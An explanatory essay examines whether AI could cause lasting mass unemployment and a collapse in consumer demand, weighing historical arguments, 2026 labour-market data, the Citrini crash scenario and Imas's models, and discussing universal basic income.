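# Mass unemployment from AI, universal basic income and the feudal scenario

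## The argument about lost customers

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did for pay. Economists have argued for two centuries about whether too much of it can hurt the businesses that adopt it. The worry is that firms that replace enough workers may run short of customers, because workers are also the people who buy what firms sell. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived this worry because it affects office and professional work as well as factory work. Some people who share the worry want governments to pay everyone a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment with no income test or work requirement, partly so that people can keep buying things.

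In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. AI removes most paid work.
2. Wages pay for most consumer spending.
3. No other spending fills the gap when wages disappear.
4. So the firms that own AI lose their market.
5. A basic income would restore it.
6. The result would be stable and acceptable.

Each premise can fail while the others hold, though people tend to accept or reject them all together. Premise 1 fails if displaced workers find other jobs at decent pay. Premise 2 is true of most working households today, but not of a retired couple living on a pension and dividends, and it would weaken if many more people lived as they do. Rich owners, governments or firms building data centres might spend enough to make premise 3 false. Even if total sales fall, an AI firm that sells mainly to other firms or to armies may keep its market while carmakers and supermarkets lose theirs, which would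 weaken premise 4. Premise 5 would fail if a basic income were too small to matter, or if it were funded by taxes on people who would have spent the money anyway.

Premise 6 differs from the first five because it concerns power as much as money. In the feudal scenario, a few owners receive most income, and everyone else lives on what the owners, or the state they control, give them. People who fear this scenario can accept the first five premises and still reject the sixth.

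### Wages, sales and total spending

Suppose an economy's firms sell $100 million of goods and services in a year. They pay $60 million of this to workers as wages, and the remaining $40 million goes to the owners. Workers spend all their wages. Owners spend $20 million on things for themselves and $20 million on new machinery. These purchases add up to the $100 million that the firms sold. One firm's wages become other firms' sales, and those sales pay for the next round of wages. Economists call this loop the circular flow.

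Suppose AI takes over most of the work and the wage bill drops to $10 million. Prices stay fixed, to keep the arithmetic simple. Workers buy $50 million less than before, and the effect on the firms depends on what the owners do.

| Case (all figures in $ million) | Wages | Basic income | Workers' purchases | Owners' purchases, including machinery | Firms' sales | Owners' income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
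| Before AI | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| AI; owners spend all they gain | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| AI; owners spend as before | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| AI; owners spend as before and pay for a basic income | 10 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40 |

If the owners spend the whole gain, whether on yachts or more machinery, sales don't fall and their income more than doubles. If they keep spending $40 million, sales halve. The owners as a group then save $50 million in wages but lose $50 million in sales, so they gain nothing from automation.

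The basic income in the last row restores sales to their old level. Whether it costs the owners anything depends on how much they would spend without it. If they would spend only as much as before, a tax of $50 million leaves them no worse off, because they would not otherwise have made the sales that pay for it. If they would spend all they gain, the tax takes $50 million that they would have spent on themselves. So the popular claim that a basic income is in the owners' own interest depends almost entirely on premise 3.

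The example leaves out banks, foreign trade and changing prices, but it includes most of the terms the argument needs. In a real economy, income that nobody spends can push interest rates down until firms borrow and invest it. The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for work, and in the example it starts at 60 percent. Total spending, or aggregate demand, is everything that households, firms, government and foreigners spend on newly produced goods and services, including machinery as well as groceries.

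The propensity to consume, which is the part of an extra dollar of income that a household spends instead of saving, differs between people. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas gives an example in which workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20. If the labour share is 60 percent, an extra dollar spread across the economy in proportion to income leads to 62 cents of consumption. If the labour share is 5 percent, the same dollar leads to about 24 cents. Imas chose these figures to show a mechanism and did not estimate them for a future economy, but it is hard to dispute that a lower labour share reduces consumption from an extra dollar, so long as owners save more of it than workers do.

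Imas also tells the argument as a parable from the economist Tom Cunningham. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, and everyone lives on fish and coconuts. When self-operating nets replace the fishers, the fishers move to the coconut groves, and cheaper fish may even leave them better off. Then someone invents a coconut harvester, and the workers have no other work to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 units, though its machines could produce 10,000.

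This outcome depends on two assumptions. Automation must reach every kind of work, since a single remaining kind kept the workers employed, and the owners must not want to consume any more than they already do. Imas doubts the second assumption because people have reliably found new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel, and thinks advanced AI will probably not shrink the economy outright.

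A firm's consumer base is the set of households able to buy its products, and it can shrink while total spending grows. In the second row of the table, total spending is unchanged, but any firm that relied on workers as customers has lost five-sixths of its sales.

### Three questions that people confuse

"Who will buy the products?" sounds like one question, but writers on the subject use it for at least three.

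The first question is whether total output falls. In the table, it falls only where the owners don't spend their gain. The second is whether mass-market firms lose sales. They do in both cases without a basic income, including the one where total output doesn't fall. The third is whether most people become poorer, and when prices can change, the answer can differ from the answers to the other two. Suppose a family's income drops by a third while AI halves the price of everything it buys. The family spends less money in shops but brings home a third more goods than before.

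Imas similarly separates output from welfare. An economy can keep growing while the loss of wages greatly harms most people in it. It can also shrink on paper while people gain from things that growth statistics leave out. Rebutting the lost-customers argument by showing that total spending would survive automation therefore answers the first question but not the third, which is presumably the one most people care about.

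### From stocking frames to robots

The Swiss economist Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi illustrated this argument with a numerical example in *Political Economy* (1815). He imagined 100,000 women who knit ten million pairs of stockings a year by hand. The stockings sell for £2.5 million, and after the cost of raw material each knitter has £20 to live on. With the stocking frame, 1,000 workers make the same quantity, and the price falls by only a tenth. Buyers spend what they save on slightly finer stockings, which employs another 100 people, and building and repairing the machines employs 100 more. By Sismondi's count, 1,200 people now live on the sum that once supported 100,000. He added that the trade also loses buyers, "for all the ruined workmen were consumers".

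This sum leaves out where most of the money goes. At the old £20 a head, 1,200 workers receive £24,000 a year, while buyers still spend more than £2 million on stockings. Well over £1.5 million must be going to somebody else, mostly to whoever owns or finances the frames. Sismondi saw this and answered that one rich manufacturer's luxuries encourage industry far less than the "honest plenty" of a hundred households. This is an early form of premise 3, and he asserted it more than he proved it. He also thought that a machine did workers no harm if it enlarged the market by making a product cheap enough for poorer people to buy for the first time. He feared the day when the whole world had become one market and no new customers remained.

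Thomas Robert Malthus, best known for his work on population, reached a related conclusion by different reasoning. His *Principles of Political Economy* appeared in April 1820, and *Editor's Intro to Ricardo's Notes on Malthus* (Sraffa and Dobb, 2005) explains that he meant it from the start as an answer to the economist David Ricardo. They disagreed about whether there could be a general glut, with unsold goods in every industry at once. Ricardo thought not, since producing goods creates the income to buy them. The economics book *No Free Lunch* quotes a passage in which Malthus granted that a nation always has the power to buy everything it makes, but thought it could lack the will. If farmers grew 50% more corn next year, he argued, much of it would go to waste. Ricardo replied that savings are also spent, because someone borrows and uses them. In the table, Ricardo expected the outcome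 in the second row, while Malthus feared the one in the third. Malthus's reluctant buyers also resemble the well-fed owners on Imas's island.

The best-known version of the argument is a joke. The story goes that Henry Ford II was showing the union leader Walter Reuther round a highly automated car factory in the 1960s and asked how Reuther would get the robots to pay their union dues. Reuther asked how Ford would get them to buy his cars.

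The story seems to be partly true. O'Toole (2014), in *Quote in the News*, reports the Quote Investigator website's findings on its origin. Reuther did claim to have had such a conversation, but in the early 1950s and with an unnamed company official. The earliest evidence comes from a conference on automation that his union held in November 1954. Other people seem to have improved the story by adding the famous name and the later decade, and the only evidence for the exchange itself is Reuther's word. The choice of a Ford makes sense because, as O'Toole notes, the retort plays on the elder Henry Ford's promise of a car cheap enough for any man on a good salary.

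According to *AUTOMATION*, Time's report on his testimony to Congress in the mid-1950s, Reuther warned of mass unemployment if the government did not plan ahead, and described an engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117.

### Martin Ford's tunnel

The software developer Martin Ford (2009), in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, gave the argument its fullest modern statement. His central claim is that jobs are the main way an economy distributes purchasing power, so a market economy cannot work without them. He asks the reader to picture a dark tunnel with about a billion lights floating through it. Each light represents a person with enough money to take part in the world's mass market, and its brightness represents that person's purchasing power. Panels on the walls represent businesses. When a light touches a panel, the light dims a little and the panel brightens,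 and soon afterwards the lights of that firm's employees brighten too.

Ford then turns to "average" people in typical jobs, such as truck drivers and office staff, who he says make up 50 to 60 percent or more of everyone employed. He removes perhaps 40 or 50 percent of their jobs and assumes the people who held them find no other work. At first costs fall, profits rise, and the brightest lights, which represent the owners and top managers, get brighter. Later, businesses compete for fewer customers. A firm that has just paid for automated machinery cannot return it, so when sales drop it cuts more jobs, which removes more customers, and eventually the owners' lights dim too.

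Ford's argument depends on the claim that a few rich customers cannot make up for many lost ones. He supports it with a thought experiment. You have an hour to sell as many $50 phones as you can, either to the two richest people in America or to a thousand ordinary people. You would choose the thousand, because two people want only a few phones, however rich they are. This is a good argument that a phone company needs many customers, but a much weaker one about total spending, since a billionaire might put the $50,000 that a thousand people no longer spend on phones towards a yacht. Ford concedes that the number of customers matters less for yachts and Ferraris, but thinks that the economy depends mainly on mass-produced goods. An economy could come to depend on other goods instead. The change might be brutal for the firms and people caught in it, but the economy would not have to collapse.

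Ford took up this objection in an online exchange with critics. He wrote that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy newly produces). Steel that a carmaker buys does not count separately, because its value is already in the price of the car. He added that businesses invest only when they expect consumers to buy later. His critics replied that machines need fuel and materials, and that somebody has to pay for those too. Ford is right about the steel, but a new robot or power station counts directly in GDP as investment. That leaves his claim about motives, that nobody builds productive capacity except to sell, eventually, to a broad public. This may well be true of a toaster factory, but an owner could also build machines to supply other owners.

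Ford compares an automated economy with the American South before the Civil War, where enslaved people did the work without wages and plantation owners held most of the wealth. That system lasted more than two centuries, which does not look like a downward spiral. Ford argues that the planters could sell their cotton abroad, whereas a fully automated world would have no outside customers. He may be right, but taken at face value, the case shows a small class of owners staying rich for generations beside a population with very little to spend, which is closer to the feudal scenario than to Ford's tunnel.

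### The argument in 2026

AI brought the question back into public debate. In 2026 the research firm Citrini raised it in a financial crash scenario, and in July the former US labour secretary Robert Reich (2026) used his column *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* to put it to a wide audience. Companies had made about $3.2 trillion of AI deals in the first half of the year, and Reich asked who the customers would be once AI had hollowed out the middle class. He writes that people in the industry have no answer. Some expect shorter working weeks, but Reich dismisses this because he expects a four-day week to bring only four days' pay.

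Reich treats at least two of the three questions as one. He predicts that profits will go to fewer and fewer owners, and also that AI companies will be worth little because demand will be too low. Both could happen, either in sequence, as in Ford's tunnel, or to different firms, but Reich doesn't specify which he means. He also doesn't mention that AI companies sell to businesses as well as households. These problems don't undermine his point about distribution, which depends only on the claim that most people would have less to spend.

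He suggests wealth taxes that pay for care and health services, a public fund that owns half of all AI shares and pays everyone a dividend, or a basic income funded by taxes on the largest corporations' profits. He hopes that AI's leaders will come to see how much they need a public with money to spend. Not all supporters of basic income share that hope. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, a piece for the Basic Income Earth Network, repeats the argument that businesses lose customers when households lose income. But Mureithi also raises a doubt about premise 6, warning that technology companies might use a guaranteed payment to buy public acceptance while they keep the ownership and the gains.

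Reich offers rather little support for premise 1. He writes that AI "will destroy millions of jobs" and names six companies that have cited it as a reason for mass layoffs. The only numerical forecast comes from the short-seller Carson Block, who expects AI to eliminate 15 percent of knowledge-worker positions within three years. That would be a very large loss, but still far short of most paid work.

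## Whether AI would cause lasting mass unemployment

Premise 1 of the lost-customers argument is that AI removes most paid work. John Maynard Keynes gave this old fear its usual name, technological unemployment, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He meant unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he expected it to be temporary. Whether unemployment caused by AI would also be temporary depends on what work replaces the lost jobs and what that work pays.

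### Losing a job and losing a living

Suppose a town has 1,000 workers who each earn $1,000 a week, or $52 million a year in total. If a new machine puts 100 of them out of work and each finds an equally good job after three months, the town loses $1.3 million in wages, or 2.5 percent of a year's pay, and then recovers. If 500 workers lose their jobs and never find others, the town loses $26 million every year.

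Now suppose everybody keeps their job, but competition from machines halves the weekly wage to $500. The wage bill again falls by $26 million. If prices don't change, workers lose as much spending power as they would if half of them were out of work. The official US unemployment rate would barely change, because it mostly counts people without a job who have recently looked for one.

So premise 1 needs a definition that includes pay. Mass unemployment is a lasting state in which a large share of the people who want paid work can't find it at a wage they can live on. A country where everyone has a job at $2 an hour could meet that definition. Joblessness also harms people in ways that lost pay doesn't explain, but the argument about customers depends on pay.

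### Why machines have not ended work so far

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats every job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, workers lose those tasks, which is the displacement effect. Production also gets cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the remaining tasks. New technology also creates tasks that nobody did before, and people do them at first. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

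Automation can offset some of the job losses it causes by making a business cheaper to expand, as happened with bank tellers in the United States. After cash machines spread, the average urban branch needed about a third fewer tellers. But branches also became cheaper to run, and banks opened over 40 percent more of them, so the number of teller jobs held roughly steady for years. It fell later, once customers could bank by phone.

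Reinstatement has been large over the long run, but it has weakened. *New Frontiers*, by David Autor and colleagues (2024), estimates that about six in ten American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, and reinstatement added back 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 percent a year while reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent. They infer both numbers from movements in each industry's labour share and do not observe the tasks directly, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but reinstatement stopped keeping up with displacement well before modern AI.

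Work may also last because people sometimes want a human to do it. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but audiences still follow human tournaments. People may feel similarly about care, teaching, worship, live music and sport. If 30 percent of spending in an economy went to services that only a person could supply, and most of that money went to pay, labour's share of income could not fall far below 30 percent. Nobody knows what the real number would be. A patient who insists on a human doctor today might accept a machine that was more accurate and cost a hundredth as much.

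### Comparative advantage and its limits

Some economists argue that people would keep their jobs even if AI were better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or teach 20 lessons in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or teach two lessons. A town has ten such systems and 100 people, and it wants 200 lessons. If the AI systems spend the hour teaching those lessons, the people can draft 100 contracts. If the people teach instead, the town gets the same 200 lessons and the systems can draft 1,000 contracts. The town is far better off with human teachers, even though each AI system teaches ten times as fast as a person.

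This shows who should teach, but not how much a teacher would earn. A person takes an hour to teach two lessons, and an AI system takes a tenth of an hour. A school will therefore pay a person no more per hour than a tenth of the system's hourly rent.

| Hourly rent of an AI system | Most a person can earn per hour | Pay for a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20 | $800 |
| $80 | $8 | $320 |
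| $20 | $2 | $80 |

The person's comparative advantage in teaching is the same in every row. If it costs $320 a week to live, the wages at the top of the table provide a comfortable living, and those in the middle barely cover the cost. At the bottom, the person works full time but earns too little to survive.

Whether AI causes lasting mass unemployment depends largely on whether it stays expensive to rent. Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that it may, because computing power is limited and its best uses will be extremely valuable. Firms would then not use AI for tasks that people can do tolerably well. This argument is sound if the shortage of computing power lasts. In ordinary trade, a highly productive country cannot double its population every year, but firms can keep adding AI systems as long as the rent exceeds the cost of building and running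 one. Each addition pushes the rent down towards that cost. For rents to stay high, new uses for AI would have to multiply about as fast as the systems themselves.

Cheaper AI also makes many goods cheaper, and $80 a week would be enough if the cost of living fell by three-quarters. A fall that large seems plausible for software or legal advice. The prices of housing and food are harder to cut because both need land and energy, which data centres may also bid for. Smith accepts that people could go short if AI outbid them for such resources.

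People whose work is worth very little can also end up with no job. An employer has to supervise a worker, correct mistakes and handle the payroll. If that costs $3 an hour, nobody will hire a person whose work is worth $2. A legal minimum wage of $7 would also prevent that person from being hired.

### Leontief's horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, much as horses had when tractors arrived on farms. The United States had about 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and three million in 1960, according to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015).

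Comparative advantage did not keep horses employed. Gregory Clark observes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that every horse could always have been employed at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for the animal's feed. The bottom row of the table shows this case.

The analogy has an obvious weakness. Horses did little for people except pull and carry, and they could not learn other work when engines took over those tasks. People can learn new kinds of work, and this ability has made reinstatement possible for two centuries. AI threatens that advantage, because if a system can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, the task may never become a human job.

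How quickly AI learns new tasks therefore matters as much as how many appear. Suppose that new tasks equal to 2 percent of all work appear each year, and that people do only the new tasks AI hasn't yet learned. People would do about 60 percent of all work if AI took 30 years to learn each task, but about 6 percent if it took three years.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) develop a fuller model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do whatever people can). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. The collapse can begin earlier if automation displaces workers faster than the economy accumulates the capital to employ them.

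Restrepo reaches a related result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). Once computers can do all the work that growth depends on, a person's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace them, and the labour share falls towards zero. People may still work in this model, and they need not be poor, since a tiny share of an enormous economy could be a decent income. But the model does not guarantee a living wage if land and energy are scarce.

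I find it hard to read these models as a prediction. They clarify the disagreement over whether some large body of work will stay beyond AI's abilities, or whether people will keep paying humans to do work even if AI can do it.

### The labour market in late 2026

US figures show no mass unemployment so far. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November even though employers cut a net 6,000 jobs. Analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. The rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year.

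Economists disagree about what these numbers mean. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients that employers can't add many jobs because nearly everyone who wants one already has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and described a market with little hiring and little firing. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker notes that job growth averaged 47,000 a month over three months. By most estimates, that is enough to keep unemployment steady when net immigration is close to zero. The labour force could be shrinking because of migration and ageing, or because people have given up looking for work, and the headline unemployment rate does not distinguish between these causes.

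If AI is already taking people's jobs, beginners in office work are likely to be affected. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare occupations by how much of the work AI could do. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to replace work rather than assist with it.

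The pattern may have another cause, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies ended a hiring spree just as ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally, and they still found the pattern when they left out technology companies. But a firm short of money might cut its junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

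Later studies have had mixed results. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that didn't, mainly because the adopters hired fewer beginners. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues found no clear disruption in the overall mix of American occupations. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records and found effects on earnings and hours close to zero. These results are compatible, because a fall in hiring among one age group in some occupations can disappear in a national average, and a survey of people who have jobs will tend to miss graduates whom nobody hired.

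Layoff announcements attract more attention than any of these studies. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. According to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November and 142,393 in the year to date, about 21 percent of all announced cuts. The year-to-date figure is 160 percent higher than in the same months of 2025. Yet announced cuts for all reasons fell 41 percent from a year earlier, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

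The AI count is a poor measure of jobs lost to AI. It jumped from 1,265 in October to almost 21,000 in November, and AI can hardly have changed that much in a month. Some planned cuts are spread over years. Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and some announced cuts never happen. But the count also excludes vacancies that firms decide not to fill, which is how Hosseini and Lichtinger think most of the damage to beginners occurs. Even if accurate, the figure of 142,393 is less than a tenth of one percent of the American labour force. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini of the labour-data firm Lightcast says of mass replacement that "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

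### A smaller share of a growing economy

The labour share supports the worry more than the unemployment rate does. Employee compensation (wages plus benefits) made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent that quarter, by the government's revised estimate. The compensation share was 51.4 percent a year earlier and 58 percent in 1980, according to Fortune (2026). The 2026 share is the lowest since 1929, when it was 49.5 percent, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*.

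A drop in workers' share of gross domestic income from 51.4 to 49.6 percent is worth roughly $580 billion a year, based on the mid-2026 rate of about $32.2 trillion a year. Total income would have to grow by about 3.6 percent after inflation to keep total pay from falling. Rainey reports that hourly pay is already falling behind inflation, having risen by 3 percent over the year to November while prices rose by 3.7 percent.

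The other half of national income didn't necessarily go to the owners of AI. The Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, points out that income other than compensation does not all go to capital. Part of it is the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, says this rent rose by 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose by 68 percent. A different measure of the labour share, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, has also fallen, from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter Popular Information.

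Most of the decline in American workers' share of income came before AI could have caused it. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes economists who disagree about how much of the decline to blame on weaker bargaining power, older kinds of automation and changes in how businesses record income. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI. AI might have caused part of the past year's faster drop, but a single year of national accounts cannot prove it.

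Together, the figures rule out mass unemployment in the United States today. They show nearly full employment with pay falling behind prices and output, which is a mild form of the problem in the town where everyone kept a job. They are much weaker evidence about the future. The number of American horses grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while railways and the telegraph spread across the country, and a horse census in 1900 would not have predicted that tractors would replace them. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for years before they collapse.

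### What forecasters expect

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made one of the most pessimistic forecasts in May 2025. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. About a year and a half later the unemployment rate is 4.0 percent, though most of the five years remain. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2025 that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of workers over about a decade but raise unemployment by only half a percentage point during the transition, because most of those displaced would find other work.

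Surveys of specialists are sensitive to wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation becoming fully automatable, the 50% date moved to 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so neither date deserves much weight. The researchers also answered in 2023, before most of the recent progress, and they were forecasting what machines could do, not what employers would use them for.

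For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2026) asked economists about work. The median economist expected that, if AI advances rapidly, the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall to about 55 percent by 2050, partly because the population is ageing. Xinhua reports that the share was 61.8 percent in November 2026. That fall would mean millions fewer people in work, but most adults would still be in the labour force. The forecast does not cover what their jobs would pay.

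## When lower wages reduce total spending

If wages do fall a long way, through lost jobs or lower pay, the argument about lost customers then depends on premise 3, that no other spending replaces what workers no longer spend. An essay built on this premise unsettled investors in February 2026.

### The Citrini scenario

James Van Geelen, founder of the research firm Citrini, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah wrote "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" as a memo from June 2028 looking back on a crash. *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes their scenario, in which companies first replace office workers with AI and make record profits. The laid-off workers spend less, which reduces sales at other companies, and those companies protect their profits by buying more AI and laying off more people. Sales fall quickly because office workers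 hold half of American jobs but account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent and share prices are 38 percent below their peak.

Van Geelen and Shah call the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy" (quoted in Brady, 2026, *The viral 'Ghost GDP' essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop*). In their scenario, debt makes the crash worse. Lenders had assumed that borrowers with excellent credit records would keep their high salaries, and the $13 trillion mortgage market starts to fail when the borrowers lose them.

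One of the most detailed replies was *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities. Flight pointed out that unemployment was 4.28 percent and that job adverts for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year. Neither figure helps much in predicting 2028. His better argument is that output can't soar while total spending collapses. In national accounting, output is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so if real output rises, at least one of these must rise too.

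Flight is right about Ghost GDP. Statisticians count a product as output when somebody buys it or it joins a firm's unsold stock. Warehouses can fill up for a few months, but then firms cut production and the ghost output disappears from the accounts. Firms in the scenario also put what they save on wages into more computing power, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. That money goes to chipmakers, builders and power companies, which pay some of it to their workers.

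Output equals spending by definition, in a depression as well as in a boom. Flight's accounting identity therefore rules out high output without buyers, but it allows output and spending to fall together.

### Say's law and income that nobody spends

In 1803, the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say set out the idea that production pays for itself, now known as Say's law and usually shortened to "supply creates its own demand". In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff explains it with barter. Joe makes shoes and Sally makes pizza, so each has something to trade for what the other makes.

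Whatever a buyer pays becomes income for somebody. If robots build a $30,000 car, more of the price goes to profit and less to wages, but the total income is still $30,000. So there is always enough income to buy everything an economy makes.

Keynes answered that people may not spend all their income. Suppose a country earns $100 million and saves $20 million, which firms borrow to buy machinery. The country sells everything it produces. Then AI moves income from workers to owners, and the country tries to save 40% of its income, but firms see no reason to buy more machinery than before.

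| All figures in $ million | Income | Consumption | Investment | Sales, which become the next round's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 100 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Second round | 80 | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| Third round | 68 | 41 | 20 | 61 |
| Where it settles | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The decline stops at $50 million, because at that income the country saves 40 percent, or $20 million, which is exactly what firms want to invest. Every sale is still somebody's income, but saving has fallen to match investment because the country has become poorer.

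Say's law therefore holds only if something turns extra saving into extra spending. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks several things would, as he explains in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* He expects AI to offer new products so attractive that people would want to spend. Prices would also fall, making the money people already hold worth more (a Pigou effect). The central bank could also create money, and somebody would invest it.

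The weakest part of this argument is its reliance on falling prices. If prices halve, a family with $5,000 in the bank can buy twice as much with it. But if the family also owes $300,000 on its house, that debt stays the same while wages probably fall. The lender gains what the family loses, and lenders tend to spend less of an extra dollar than indebted families do. The Citrini scenario is strongest on this point, and neither Cowen nor Flight addresses the mortgages in it.

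Cowen also argues that AI's owners can't earn billions unless prices are low enough for most people to buy a lot, since the revenue must come from somewhere. That is true if the owners sell to most people, but they could also earn their billions by selling to each other.

### Imas's island in numbers

Imas wanted to know what it would take for output to fall. In his simplest model there is no investment, so firms produce only what households want to consume:

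output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − propensity to consume)

Baseline consumption is the amount households spend regardless of their income that year. The propensity to consume is the average for the whole economy. It starts at 0.62 because Imas again assumes that workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents.

Suppose baseline consumption is 38. Those purchases become 38 of income, and households spend 62 percent of it, or 23.6. That also becomes income and leads to another 14.6 of purchases, and so on. The rounds add up to 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100.

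Then AI reduces the labour share to 5 percent and lowers prices by 30 percent. Lower prices raise baseline consumption only to 40, because Imas assumes satiation, meaning that people already have nearly all the goods they want.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Propensity to consume | 0.62 | 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235 |
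| Output | 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100 | 40 ÷ 0.765 ≈ 52 |

Baseline consumption has gone up, but the later rounds of spending are much smaller. The first 40 of spending leads to only 9.4 more, which then leads to another 2.2. Output falls by nearly 48 percent, even though the economy could produce far more than before. This would be about twice the drop in the Great Depression, when American output fell by roughly a quarter.

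The result depends heavily on how much people buy when goods get cheaper. With a labour share of 5 percent, output would stay at 100 if baseline consumption rose to 76.5 instead of 40. If baseline consumption rose to a little over 80, output could not fall even if workers earned nothing. But with Imas's figure of 40, output falls once the labour share drops below about 57 percent.

That last number is a good reason to be careful with the model. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, the American labour share has fallen from 63.9 to 52.8 percent since 2000. If baseline consumption had stayed the same, Imas's formula would imply an 18 percent fall in output, but real output grew by well over half. Either people kept finding new things to buy or the unspent income went into investment, and probably both.

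### What could absorb the owners' savings

Imas's second version includes investment. Output again starts at 100, and firms invest 15 percent of it. After the labour share collapses, consumption is so low that firms would have to invest more than half of all output to keep output at 100. Imas considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in, though China has invested over 40 percent of its output for most of this century.

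Instead, output falls to about 37. This assumes that baseline consumption is 23 and that firms keep investing 15 percent of their sales, so the formula gives 23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) ≈ 37. Investment doesn't prevent the fall, because firms that expect fewer customers buy fewer machines, and the capital stock shrinks along with sales.

Investment could rise if firms had something new to make. This is why satiation matters so much. Imas borrows an example from the economist Luis Garicano. In 1800, lighting a home cost a day's wage, and by the 1990s the price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000. Nobody wanted 40,000 times as much light, so lighting became a tiny part of the economy. (One reader of the essay replied that people do use about 13,000 times as much, which is not much of a ceiling.)

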